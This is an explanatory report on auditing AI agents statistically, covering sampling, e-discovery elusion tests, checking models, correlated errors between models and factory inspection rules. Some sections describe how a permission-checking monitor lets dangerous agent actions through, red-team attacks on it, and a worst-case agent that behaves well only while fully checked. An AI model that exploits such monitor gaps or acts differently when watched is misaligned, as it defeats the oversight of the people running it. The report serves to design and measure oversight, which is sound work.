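In stratified sampling, the firm divides the cases into groups (strata), for example by customer segment, amount or confidence score, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can sample some groups more heavily, as long as it weights the results to correct for this.

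Suppose 500 of the 9,000 refunds are above $500. The firm reviews 100 of these and 350 of the other 8,500, so the weights are 5 and about 24. If reviewers find 3 errors among the larger refunds and 1 among the rest, the estimate is 3 × 5 + 1 × 24, or 39 errors. Without the weights, the estimate would be 4/450 of 9,000, or 80 errors. The firm can easily make this mistake if its reporting software treats every reviewed case alike.

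There are three common ways to divide a fixed number of reviews among the strata. The firm can give each the same number, give each a share in proportion to its size, or use Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise overall estimate. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's share is proportional to

size of the stratum × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

Large strata with many errors get the most reviews. The drawback is that the firm has to know the error rates already.

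Choi and colleagues compared the three ways of dividing the checks by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it got about 80.5% right. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers checked, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, 2.46 points when each group got checks in proportion to its size, and 2.41 points under Neyman allocation. Most answers fell into one or two confidence groups, so equal division put most of the checks into groups that made up little of the total.

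The confidence scores in this test were badly calibrated, but the estimates were still unbiased. The scores only sort cases into groups, and random sampling within each group keeps the estimates unbiased. An agent's unreliable confidence scores can therefore still be useful for sampling.

The refunds firm would gain much less precision than these results suggest. Suppose it splits the 9,000 cases into 3,000 that scored 90% to 97%, of which 30 are wrong, and 6,000 that scored higher, of which 20 are wrong. If it divides 450 reviews in proportion to group size, its estimate of the number of errors is typically off by about 31, compared with about 30 under Neyman allocation. Errors are so rare in both groups that no way of dividing 450 reviews would find many more of them. The better reason to stratify is to make sure the firm learns something about each group it cares about.

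Choi and colleagues also tested a way to approximate Neyman allocation without knowing the error rates. They first checked a pilot of 10 cases in every stratum, then used the results to divide the remaining checks. A small adjustment keeps the estimated error rate above zero for a stratum with no errors in its pilot. For refunds, a pilot of 10 would almost always find no errors in any stratum, so every stratum would get the same estimate and the method would divide the remaining checks in proportion to stratum size. The method also needs its own formula for combining the pilot with the later checks, because pooling them can bias the result.

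A sensible default is to divide most of the sample among groups in proportion to their size and set a minimum for each group that matters. If the minimum is 60 cases and reviewers find no errors in them, the group's error rate is probably below 5%. The 450 weekly reviews would meet that minimum for only seven groups, with almost nothing left over, so the firm can't stratify by segment, amount and score all at once.

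### The elusion test in lawsuits

Lawyers were sampling discarded cases before firms had AI agents. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, sometimes from a collection of millions. Lawyers search by keyword or use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from their decisions and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance. The documents they set aside are called the null set. Lawyers presume these are irrelevant, according to a glossary by the researchers Grossman and Cormack that courts rely on. They check this with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the null set and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate.

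Courts have accepted the test as a reasonable request. In a case about the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder, the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, and the manufacturer objected to the cost. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) found that the sample was reasonable and proportionate to the case, and that the manufacturer had offered no evidence of the burden. A 2023 order in another case, described by FindLaw, required Deal Genius to run an elusion test, hand over any relevant documents it found, and disclose the sizes of the null set and the sample. A firm should record the same two numbers for its agent, because the weights depend on them.

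According to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)*, practitioners have tacitly settled on samples with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 to 5 percentage points. For a large null set, that means roughly 400 to 2,400 documents. Users of Relativity, a widely used review product, choose the confidence level and margin themselves, according to its manual, *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*. The plaintiffs in the drug case proposed 95% confidence and a margin of 2 percentage points.

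Lilith Bat-Leah, who wrote the ACEDS article and works for the e-discovery company Epiq, objects to choosing a sample size by habit. Her follow-up, ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, shows why with an example. Lawyers sample 383 of 100,000 unread documents and find 5 relevant ones, which implies that 400 to 3,000 relevant documents remain unread. If they have already found 30,000 relevant documents, that is 91% to 99% of the total. If they have found only 4,000, it is 57% to 91%.

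The refunds firm should judge its threshold this way too. Even if it finds only 2 errors in a sample of 450 cases, a rate of 0.4%, the full 9,000 could contain 11 to 145 errors. Escalation sends another 50 errors to people, which could be anywhere from 26% to 82% of the agent's errors.

Bat-Leah bases the sample size on what the lawyers can accept. For them to have found at least 75% of the relevant documents, at most 1,333 of the unread documents, or 1.33%, can be relevant. A sample of 1,078 unread documents with no more than 7 relevant ones is enough to show this. The refunds firm could show that fewer than 1% of its unreviewed cases are wrong by reviewing 1,840 of them, about four weeks' worth, and finding at most 10 errors.

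An agent that meets the standard can still fail with a sample sized this way. At a true error rate of 0.56%, the refunds firm should expect about 10 errors in 1,840 cases, which gives it only a slightly better than even chance of passing. A firm that wants to pass reliably needs a larger sample.

### Critics of the elusion test

An elusion test covers only the documents nobody read, so it misses mistakes made by the people who read the rest. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and an elusion test suggests that the 4 million unread documents include 80,000 relevant ones. On those figures, the review has found 76% of the relevant documents. Samples of the documents the reviewers read then show that 10% of those marked relevant were not,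 and that 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant, which lowers the share found to 37%.

The size of the drop depends on the assumed 40%, but the article also cites real comparisons. In a 2024 study that Grossman co-wrote, elusion tests overstated the share found by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. The law firm Redgrave reported in June 2026 that an elusion test had put the share at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. Cameron adds in *Gen AI TAR* that a team of 24 had reviewed the collection of 45,004 documents. The software had thrown away nothing relevant, but the team had marked relevant documents as irrelevant.

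Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS critique, works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. Grossman also designed the alternative method that her study favoured, as a court-appointed expert in a 2018 antitrust case over chicken prices. It samples 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 unread. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes it as a frequently cited model. Judges have required it in later lawsuits over insulin prices and over sexual assaults on Uber passengers. In the insulin case, the defendant wanted to leave out documents that had been through quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that the judge feared this would make the results opaque.

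The refunds firm has the same gap if it samples only the 9,000. Suppose its reviewers catch 30 of the 50 escalated errors and approve the other 20. Even a perfect estimate for the 9,000 would give a total of 80 errors instead of 100. The firm therefore also needs either a second person to recheck a random sample of the approved escalations, or a catch rate measured with planted errors to correct the count.

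### Mistakes in drawing and reviewing the sample

The weights are valid only if software picks the cases at random from a complete list. If someone instead takes the latest 450 cases on a Friday afternoon, the sample will miss a fault that affected only Tuesday's refunds. Picking short cases because they are quick to review is worse, since Hathidara's results suggest that long runs are more likely to fail. Suppose 7,200 of the 9,000 cases are short and contain 20 of the 50 errors. A sample of short cases alone would lead the firm to expect 25 errors in the 9,000, half the true number.

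Reviewers shouldn't choose the cases either. Some will pick easy ones to finish sooner, and others will pick suspicious ones to find errors. Suspicious cases are worth checking, but the firm should count any errors in them separately, with a weight of 1.

Replacing a case that a reviewer can't decide, perhaps because the order record is missing, may make the error rate look too low, since the agent may well get more of those cases wrong. If reviewers find 2 errors in a sample of 450 cases and can't decide 9 of the rest, the firm should report that between 0.4% and 2.4% of the sample is wrong, and then try to settle the 9.

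Reviewers who see the agent's decision tend to agree with it, and those who know that a case comes from the unreviewed pile expect the decision to be correct. Forrest lists the same expectation as one reason legal reviewers miss relevant documents in validation samples. The firm can mix the 450 sampled refunds into the escalation queue without marking them, which also raises the proportion of wrong cases in what reviewers see from 0.6% to 3.6%. It can hide the agent's decision until the reviewer has decided. The sample can then give reviewers the practice in deciding cases from scratch that Reid and colleagues recommend.

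Hiding the agent's verdict from reviewers creates more disagreements to sort out. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct refunds, a sample of 450 will produce 4 or 5 false alarms and only 2 or 3 real errors, and a firm that counts them all will estimate an error rate nearly three times the real one. After the reviewer decides, someone should compare the two verdicts, recheck every disagreement and log which decisions changed. That takes perhaps half an hour a week.

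## Using a second model to check every action

A firm can use a random sample to estimate how many errors remain in the cases nobody checks, but sampling stops few of them. Many firms therefore use a checking model, a second AI model that looks at every action and accepts or flags it. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI review spread. Anthropic says the health company Garner Health has made Claude Code's automated permission check the default for all 550 of its employees.

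Suppose the invented refunds firm has a checking model that accepts 98% of right refunds and 30% of wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refunds | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Wrong refunds | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 9,732 | 268 | 10,000 |

People review the 268 flagged cases in about 13 hours, for $536. That is about $8 for each error they see, plus the cost of running the checker, compared with $40 for each error when they review cases below the 90% confidence threshold. About a quarter of the flagged cases are wrong, so errors are common enough to hold a reviewer's attention. If the checker is as good at spotting severe errors as ordinary ones, it flags both severe errors in about half of all weeks.

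The firm still needs people to review some of the refunds the checker accepts. The 9,732 accepted refunds contain 30 errors, and only a random sample of them will show whether that number is growing. A weekly sample of 450 contains one or two of these errors on average, and about one sample in four contains none. The firm also needs human verdicts, usually called labels, on both right and wrong refunds to measure how often the checker flags right ones and accepts wrong ones. Without those two rates, it can't work out the agent's accuracy from the checker's verdicts.

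### From acceptance rate to accuracy

The checker accepts 97.3% of refunds, but the agent gets 99% right. A firm that treated the acceptance rate as the agent's accuracy would report 268 errors a week when the agent makes 100.

To correct for this, start with the fact that the checker accepts some right actions and some wrong ones:

share accepted = accuracy × share of right actions accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong actions accepted

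For the refunds, that is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.9732. Subtracting the share of wrong actions accepted from both sides leaves accuracy multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates. Dividing by that difference gives

accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong actions accepted) ÷ (share of right actions accepted − share of wrong actions accepted)

With the invented firm's figures, this is (97.32 − 30) ÷ (98 − 30), or 99%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that judge other models' work.

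The raw acceptance rate can also overstate the agent's accuracy. With this checker, it does so when fewer than about 94% of refunds are right, and it understates accuracy above that level. If the agent's accuracy fell to 80%, the checker would still accept 84% of refunds. The acceptance rate falls by only 0.68 points for each point of accuracy the agent loses, so it shows only part of any decline.

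The correction is very sensitive to the firm's estimate of how many correct refunds the checker accepts. Suppose the checker still accepts 97.32% of all refunds, but that estimate is slightly wrong.

| Firm's figure for right refunds accepted | Corrected accuracy | Implied errors a week |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 100.5% | Fewer than none |
| 97.5% | 99.7% | 27 |
| 98% (the true figure) | 99.0% | 100 |
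| 98.5% | 98.3% | 172 |

To know this rate to within half a percentage point, the firm needs people to confirm about 3,000 correct refunds, which takes 150 hours and costs $6,000. The share of wrong refunds that the checker accepts matters much less. If the firm assumed this share was 20% instead of 30%, it would estimate 87 errors, and if it assumed 40%, it would estimate 117.

The labels also have to be correct. If the reviewers who measured the checker caught only 60% of the agent's errors, they would have counted the other 40% as correct refunds. Assuming the checker is equally likely to flag the errors they missed and the errors they caught, the formula gives an accuracy of 99.4%, or 60 errors a week. Choi and colleagues explain that a firm that treats fallible human verdicts as the truth measures only how well the checker agrees with its reviewers.

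### Why an accurate checker can save nothing

If the firm needs 3,000 human labels to use its checker, it could instead have people label a random sample of 3,000 refunds and count the errors directly. It would find about 30, which implies between 70 and 142 errors a week. The checker, with the same number of labels, gives a range of 27 to 172.

The difference arises because 198 of the 268 flagged refunds are false alarms, and the firm estimates the number of errors by subtracting the false alarms it expects. A small mistake in the checker's assumed false alarm rate, applied to 9,900 correct refunds, can put that estimate off by as much as the actual number of errors.

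Choi and colleagues express this as a ratio: the labels a plain random audit needs, divided by the labels needed to measure the checker, for an equally precise estimate. Let *A* be the agent's accuracy, *r* the share of right actions the checker accepts and *w* the share of wrong ones. The ratio is

*A*(1 − *A*)(*r* − *w*)² ÷ (*A*√(*r*(1 − *r*)) + (1 − *A*)√(*w*(1 − *w*)))²

A checker saves labels only if the ratio is above 1. The refunds checker's ratio is 0.22, so measuring accuracy with it takes about four and a half times as many labels as a random audit. To match the random audit, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of correct refunds to about 0.4%.

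The formula depends on the gap between *r* and *w*, which has little to do with the checker's overall accuracy. The refunds checker judges 97.7% of cases correctly, but a checker that accepted every refund would be right 99% of the time and give the firm no information.

Choi and colleagues audited GPT-5.5's answers directly and also tested whether a checking model would reduce the number of labels. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers to up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, which produced 56 pairs and over 413,000 judgments.

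Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. The highest ratio, 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, but the ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a checker that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often. On a second set of questions that included images, no pair saved any labels.

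These results make the checkers look better than they would in practice. They assume that the firm labels right and wrong cases in the best proportion, which for the refunds firm is about 30 right cases for each wrong one, and they leave out the cost of finding the wrong cases. At an error rate of 1%, a firm has to review about 10,000 refunds to find 100 wrong ones, so the best time to collect them is during full review. Because the checker costs money to run, even the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even amount, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. At $2 a label, four of the six would have been worthwhile.

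Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. None of the seven judges they tested estimated a model's win rate more precisely than human votes alone would have, although the strongest came closer. On an easier set of tasks, even a small model gave a more precise estimate than human judgments alone. They also found that a checker helps most when the agent is right about half the time, which is far from the case of a refunds agent that is right 99% of the time.

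A checker can stop errors cheaply even if it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to measure the agent. The refunds checker, for example, sends 70 errors to people for $536.

### Combining the checker with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use a checker's verdicts. It needs no separate estimates of the checker's two error rates. People label a random sample of cases that the checker has also judged, and the firm uses the difference between the two sets of verdicts to correct the checker's overall score:

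estimated accuracy = share the checker accepts among all cases + average of (human verdict − checker verdict) in the sample

Suppose people label 450 refunds and find 446 right, while the checker accepted 437 of the same 450. The difference is 9 cases, or 2 percentage points. Adding those 2 points to the checker's overall acceptance rate of 97.3% gives 99.3%.

For the refunds firm, this simple version would be less precise than ignoring the checker, because the checker is wrong about 2.3% of refunds while the agent is wrong about only 1%. A refinement called PPI++ weights the checker's verdicts to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the checker is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate relies only on the human sample. The best weight for the refunds checker is about a quarter, which makes an estimate from 450 human reviews as precise as one from about 540 without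 the checker.

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a larger gain on 568 recorded conversations between users and AI agents, which experts had labelled safe or risky. The checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called about 65.5% of them risky, 13 percentage points more than the experts did. The method corrected for this, and 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 would have without the checker. When the researchers also divided the conversations by application, such as finance or programming, 100 labels were equivalent to 157. About half of these conversations were risky, so the researchers had far more errors to learn from than a refunds firm would.

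The choice between the two methods depends partly on whether the agent's accuracy or the checker's error rates are likely to change. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out when prediction-powered methods are more precise than the error-rate correction. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered methods become biased if the agent's accuracy changes after people label the sample. The error-rate correction still works after that change, as long as the checker accepts the same shares of right and wrong actions as before.

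That condition may fail when the firm replaces the agent. Suppose a new version makes 150 errors a week instead of 100, but explains its correct refunds more clearly, so the checker accepts 99% of those. The overall acceptance rate rises to 98%. Using the checker's old error rates, the firm would calculate that the new agent is 99.9% accurate and makes 5 errors a week.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that something like this happens with real models. On biology questions, the gap between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that one checker accepted was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for another. In one comparison, using the same checker error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before relying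 on any correction, which uses some of the labels that sharing the rates was meant to save. The refunds firm should measure its checker again whenever it changes the agent.

### Error rates of Anthropic's permission check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, is unusual in reporting both the false positive and false negative rates of a checking model in use. The model decides whether a coding agent's action can go ahead without a person's approval. It does not check actions that only read data, or file edits inside the user's project, which are easy to undo.

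| Test set | Cases | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% is about 9 misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher than the sample suggests, because Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The check's miss rate on the artificial cases was only a third as high, so firms that test a checker only with errors they have invented may underestimate how much it misses.

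Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by using only the check's quick first stage, which let through 6.6% of the real ones but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A refunds checker with that false alarm rate would flag about 840 correct refunds a week. With the full check's rates, it would flag about 123 refunds a week, 83 of them incorrect, and measuring the agent's accuracy would take only about two-thirds as many labels as a random audit. But checking refunds is a different task, so a firm can't assume it will get the same rates.

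In Anthropic's August comparison, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6%. The 0.4% from March makes it unlikely that the check did so well by blocking almost everything, though Anthropic measured that figure on different actions and an earlier version. The check missed a smaller share of these commands (11%) than of the 52 real cases. The August commands were clearly dangerous, while the real cases were often harder to judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

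People did not judge the 52 real cases under the same conditions, so the two sets of results don't show how the check compares with a careful reviewer. Anthropic wrote in March that the check was a big improvement for users who had turned approval off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

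Between those dates, Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial cases, and Anthropic strengthened it. On the combined set, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic never saw, the stronger check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% rate does not apply to ordinary use.

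### Errors that the agent and the checker share

A checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent. If both models misread the rule on opened items in the same way, the agent pays the refund and the checker accepts it every time the case comes up.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

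Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a grader that made the same mistake marked the wrong answer as right. They also marked down more accurate models. This measurement is closer to the refunds firm's situation than a comparison of two checkers, though the questions came from academic tests.

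A year later, newer models still shared many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By that measure, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5.

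Models may share errors because some questions are hard for all of them. Hossain and colleagues used the smaller models' results to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation among leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. They could not identify the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and moving to each vendor's more expensive models did not remove them. It lists training data, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons but can't separate their effects.

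A second checker would therefore help the refunds firm less than it might expect. If each checker misses 30% of the week's 100 wrong refunds and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9, so the second checker catches 21 that the first missed. If their misses are correlated at 0.56, both miss about 21, so the second catches only about 9 more. The second checker also adds false alarms for people to review.

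Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent verdicts, but not necessarily more accurate ones. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the leading models' errors were almost unrelated to the smaller models' errors, with a correlation of 0.07. A group of 11 judges of both kinds provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

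The refunds firm can reduce shared errors by giving the checker different information from the agent. Anthropic's permission check did worse on the real dangerous actions when it was shown the agent's explanations and tool results. A refunds checker should read the customer's request and look up the order itself instead of relying on the agent's summary. An ordinary program can compare the refund's amounts and dates with the order record, and it will not misread the policy as a language model might. People reviewing a random sample of accepted refunds can find errors that both models share if they decide each case before seeing either verdict.

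## Rules for cutting review in steps and restoring it

Once a firm knows its reviewers' catch rate and has set its threshold and its sample, it can start to cut review of everything else. It needs written rules for when review may fall and when it must rise again. Factories have used such rules since the 1940s to decide how many finished goods to inspect, and their methods carry over to AI agents with some changes.

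### Before the first cut

The firm needs a written definition of an error. If one reviewer marks a $12 goodwill overpayment as wrong and another doesn't, the recorded error rate will depend on who is reviewing. The firm can have two reviewers decide the same 200 refunds separately, then write down how it settles each disagreement. It should define severe errors separately. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sorts defects into critical, major and minor, and applies its rules to each class independently.

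The firm also needs to know what share of planted errors reviewers caught during full review, and it needs enough reviewed cases from a long enough period. A week of full review would include enough errors to estimate the overall error rate, but it may miss the returns that follow a holiday sale. The ISO standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005) covers when a buyer may accept some batches of goods without inspecting them. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it requires six months of good enough quality first. Few firms will wait that long with an agent, but four weeks would at least cover a monthly cycle.

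### Dodge's plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. It works as follows:

1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are right.
2. Then check only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen at random.
3. On finding a wrong item, go back to step 1.

Inspectors replace the wrong items they find with right ones. If *p* is the share of items that are wrong, Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average coverage over a long run as

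coverage = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)ⁱ)

and the share of items that are wrong and escape as

escaped errors = *p* × (1 − coverage)

The term (1 − *p*)ⁱ is the chance that *i* items in a row are right. When errors are rare, it is close to 1 and coverage stays near *f*. When errors are common, it is close to zero and coverage approaches 100%.

Suppose the invented refunds firm applies the plan to all 10,000 weekly cases, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 10%, and its reviewers catch every error in the cases they review.

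| Agent's error rate | Average coverage | Reviews a week | Share of cases that are escaped errors | Escaped errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 1,090 | 0.09% | 9 |
| 1% | 23% | 2,330 | 0.77% | 77 |
| 2.1% | 48% | 4,810 | 1.09% | 109 |
| 5% | 95% | 9,490 | 0.25% | 25 |

If a bad update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 5%, coverage rises from 23% to 95%, and fewer errors escape than before. Escaped errors peak at about 1.1% of all cases, when the agent's error rate is about 2.1%. At that rate errors are fairly common, but reviewers still often see 100 correct cases in a row. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit, and a firm can set it by choosing *i* and *f*.

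These are long-run averages. Just after the update, the firm is probably still sampling, and it takes 200 cases on average for a reviewer to find the first error. About nine wrong refunds get through in that time. To be 95% sure of finding an error, the firm needs about 600 cases. The plan also assumes that reviewers check each sampled case immediately. If they check Monday's sample on Tuesday morning, a whole day's refunds have already gone out, including about 64 errors that nobody sampled.

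### Less abrupt versions

Hryniewicz considers the return to full checking after a single error the weakest point of Dodge's plan. At the agent's usual 1% error rate, reviewers would check every one of about 170 cases, sample from the next 1,000, and then start again. This cycle would repeat eight or nine times a week, which would be impractical to staff.

In 1951 Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, proposed a gentler version, in which inspectors keep sampling after an error and return to full checking only if they find another among the next *k* sampled items. With *k* = 100, the refunds firm would return to full checking three or four times a week. But the firm would take about 400 cases to react to the bad update, twice as many as under the stricter version. Another version has inspectors check the next four items after any error, in case quality has suddenly dropped.

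Other statisticians changed the plan in different ways. In one version, inspectors who find a wrong item also check the rest of the group it came from. For the refunds firm, that would mean checking the nine other cases in the same group of ten. Belyaev's 1975 plan makes it harder to leave full checking, because an error partway through a run makes the next run longer. With a starting run of 100, an agent that gets 1% or more of its cases wrong would eventually stay under full checking for good. Lieberman and Solomon's 1955 plan has several sampling rates, each lower than the last, so a good record reduces checking gradually.

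### Switching rules

Dodge's plan handles items one at a time, while the more widely used standards apply to batches, or lots. According to the US standards agency NIST, the American standard ANSI Z1.4 and the international standard ISO 2859 both grew out of a US military standard of 1963, and their basic tables are still the same. An inspector checks a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. Switching rules then determine how strictly the inspector checks the next lots.

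The 1989 military version has three levels of inspection: normal, tightened and reduced.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two out of five or fewer lots in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accept ten lots in a row with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is desirable |
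| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to no acceptance at all | Inspectors reject five lots in total under tightened inspection |

A supplier needs at least ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad lot. After the last change in the table, inspection can resume only once the supplier has taken corrective action, and then at the tightened level. ISO 2859 is similar but uses a running score, which has to reach 30 before inspectors can move to the reduced level, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

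Skip-lot inspection goes further by accepting some lots without checking them. Dodge introduced it in 1955 to reduce the inspection of goods with a good record, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). Under the ISO rules of 2005, inspectors check between one lot in two and one lot in five, chosen at random. To qualify, a product must have a stable design and at least ten accepted lots in a row, with no tightened inspection during the qualifying period. The rules exclude any product that can have critical defects. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) has added skip-lot inspection to the main standard's switching rules.

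Meta's rule for merging code without human review resembles skip-lot inspection, since each type of automated task must build up its own 60-day record. The blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (tianpan.co) proposes using the factory methods for agents in general, with a separate lot for each workflow because workflows make mistakes at different rates. ISO similarly limits its rules to one producer using one process.

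Suppose the invented refunds firm treats each week's 9,000 high-scoring cases as a lot, reviews 450 of them and rejects the lot if 6 or more of the reviewed cases are wrong. If the agent hasn't changed, the firm will reject about one lot in 25 by chance. Under the two-in-five rule, it wouldn't tighten review after one such rejection. If the number of errors doubles to 100 a week, it will reject 38% of lots and have a 63% chance of two rejections within five weeks. The firm could therefore easily miss a doubling for a month.

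tianpan.co recommends that people review everything in a rejected lot. For a week's refunds, that means 8,550 more reviews, or about 430 hours. With daily lots it would take about 60 hours, but each day's sample would contain only 64 cases and would say very little about that day.

### Three assumptions that agents break

Dodge assumed that the production process was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines this as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. The actions of AI agents often meet neither condition.

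Their error rates change when a developer updates the model or the firm edits its instructions. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits escaped errors without a stable process, but the limit is different. Hryniewicz gives it as

(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 + *i* × *f*)

For the refunds firm's plan, that is 8.2% instead of 1.1%. The worst case is an agent that gets everything right during full checking and everything wrong during sampling. On average, nine wrong cases pass before a reviewer finds the tenth, and sampling resumes after 100 right cases, so 9 cases in every 110 are escaped errors. Hryniewicz reports a critic's objection that only an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector would behave like this. An ordinary agent wouldn't, but a fraudster might come close, because customers can tell which phase the firm is in if refunds take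 seconds when nobody is checking and a day when somebody is.

Agents' errors also tend to come in clusters. Suppose the refunds agent gets every sale item wrong and customers return sale items mostly on Mondays. A run of 100 correct refunds on Tuesday doesn't show that the agent will get next Monday's refunds right. The firm can require the run to cover at least a full week and every common type of refund.

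The most damaging assumption is that reviewers catch every error in the cases they review. If they catch only a share *c* of those errors, the firm must replace *p* with *c* × *p* in the formula for coverage, and the share of cases with uncaught errors becomes *p* × (1 − *c* × coverage). The results after the bad update, when 5% of refunds are wrong, are as follows.

| Catch rate | Average coverage | Share of cases that are escaped errors |
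|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 58% | 3.5% |
| 14% | 18% | 4.9% |

Reviewers who catch half the errors let through 14 times as many as perfect reviewers would. They miss half the errors in the work they check, and they also check less work, because each missed error counts towards the run of 100 that ends full checking. If reviewers caught 14% of errors, the plan would check a smaller share of this agent's work than it would if the agent made a fifth as many errors and reviewers caught them all.

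### Tests a firm can check every day

A manager who checks the sample every morning and acts on the first bad-looking figure will eventually react to random variation. An ordinary statistical test keeps to a 5% false-alarm rate only if the firm fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Someone who checks such a test continually is certain to get a false alarm eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

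They use tests that work like a series of bets. Say the refunds firm wants an alarm if more than 1% of its high-scoring cases are wrong. It can set up the test in four steps:

1. Start with an imaginary $1 and choose an error rate that would be clearly bad, such as 3%.
2. For each wrong case in the sample, multiply the money by 3, because an error is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%.
3. For each right case, multiply it by 0.98, which is 97% divided by 99%.
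4. Raise the alarm if the money reaches $20.

If the true error rate is 1% or lower, the bet doesn't make money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the money reaches $20 after roughly 85 sampled cases. At 3% it takes about 230, and at 2% about 1,500.

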